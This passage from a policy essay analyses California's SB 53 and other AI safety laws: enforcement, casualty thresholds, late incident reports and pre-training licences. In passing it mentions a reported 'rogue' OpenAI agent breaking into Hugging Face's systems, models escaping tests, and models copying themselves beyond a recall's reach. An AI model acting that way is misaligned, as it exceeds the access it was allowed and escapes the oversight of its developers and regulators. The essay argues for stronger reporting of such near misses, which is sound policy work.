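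SB 53 has been more useful for holding companies to their own promises. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated the law by releasing Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before SB 53, breaking such a promise would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI. The complaint also supports a criticism in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An outside group noticed the missing documents because they were supposed to be public, but it could not have noticed if OpenAI had skipped an internal test.

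California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the break-in, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Bonta could sue whether or not SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident, because the law leaves companies' duties under other laws intact.

### Why these laws are not about extinction

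A court can establish that 51 people died or that a warehouse burned down. No court could hear a case after human extinction, and beforehand experts' estimates of its probability would differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires of them. If a state penalised any developer that "endangered humanity", a prosecutor could sue every leading laboratory or none, depending on whether they shared the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or of Yann LeCun.

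Thresholds also make it easier for sceptical legislators to vote for a law. They still cover extinction, which would kill far more than 50 people. The dangers California lists, such as an AI helping to make a biological weapon or evading control, are also the usual first steps in accounts of how AI might end humanity. A company that takes them seriously will do some of the work needed to prevent extinction.

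The figures are less precise than they look. A regulator can count casualties after an accident, but before one it must decide whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", and the statutes do not specify how likely the harm has to be. The states use the same words and maximum penalties whether a risk could kill 50 people or everyone, although a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone surely ought to be material even if the same chance of killing 50 might not be.

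Thresholds based on deaths and dollars of damage also miss existential outcomes that involve neither. The American states' definitions would not cover a company using AI to take permanent control of a country without killing anyone or damaging property. The EU's reference to society as a whole might cover this, but it would be harder to enforce because officials would have to judge what counts as serious harm to society, and people would disagree about that.

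### Reports that arrive too late

One objection to incident reports is that some harms leave no time to learn from them. If people permanently lost control of an AI, a report to the Office of Emergency Services would come too late to help, whether it was due within 15 days or 72 hours.

This objection is strong against relying on reports of catastrophes but weaker against relying on reports of smaller failures. Airlines report near misses so that investigators can fix a fault before it causes a crash. A model that escapes from a test without hurting anyone is a similar near miss, and the next developer could learn from it. But the American laws leave out most such cases. California's reports are also exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries, which may be too late and too vague to help other developers.

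Developers have some duties before anything goes wrong. In California they must assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary when they release a model, but they don't need an official's approval to release it. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks and letting the AI Office intervene. But even a recall would not reach copies that users had downloaded or that the model had made of itself. None of the four regimes requires a licence before training, as Yoshua Bengio requested at the Security Council. Of these measures, only such a licence could prevent a dangerous model from being created.

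A lower reporting threshold would be much easier to introduce. Legislators could require a report whenever a frontier model escaped from a test or entered another organisation's systems without permission, and keep the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds for other duties. Companies would send more reports, some of them trivial, but officials could ignore the trivial ones more easily than they could discover an unreported escape. California must review parts of SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The review covers the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, which left out the break-in at Hugging Face.
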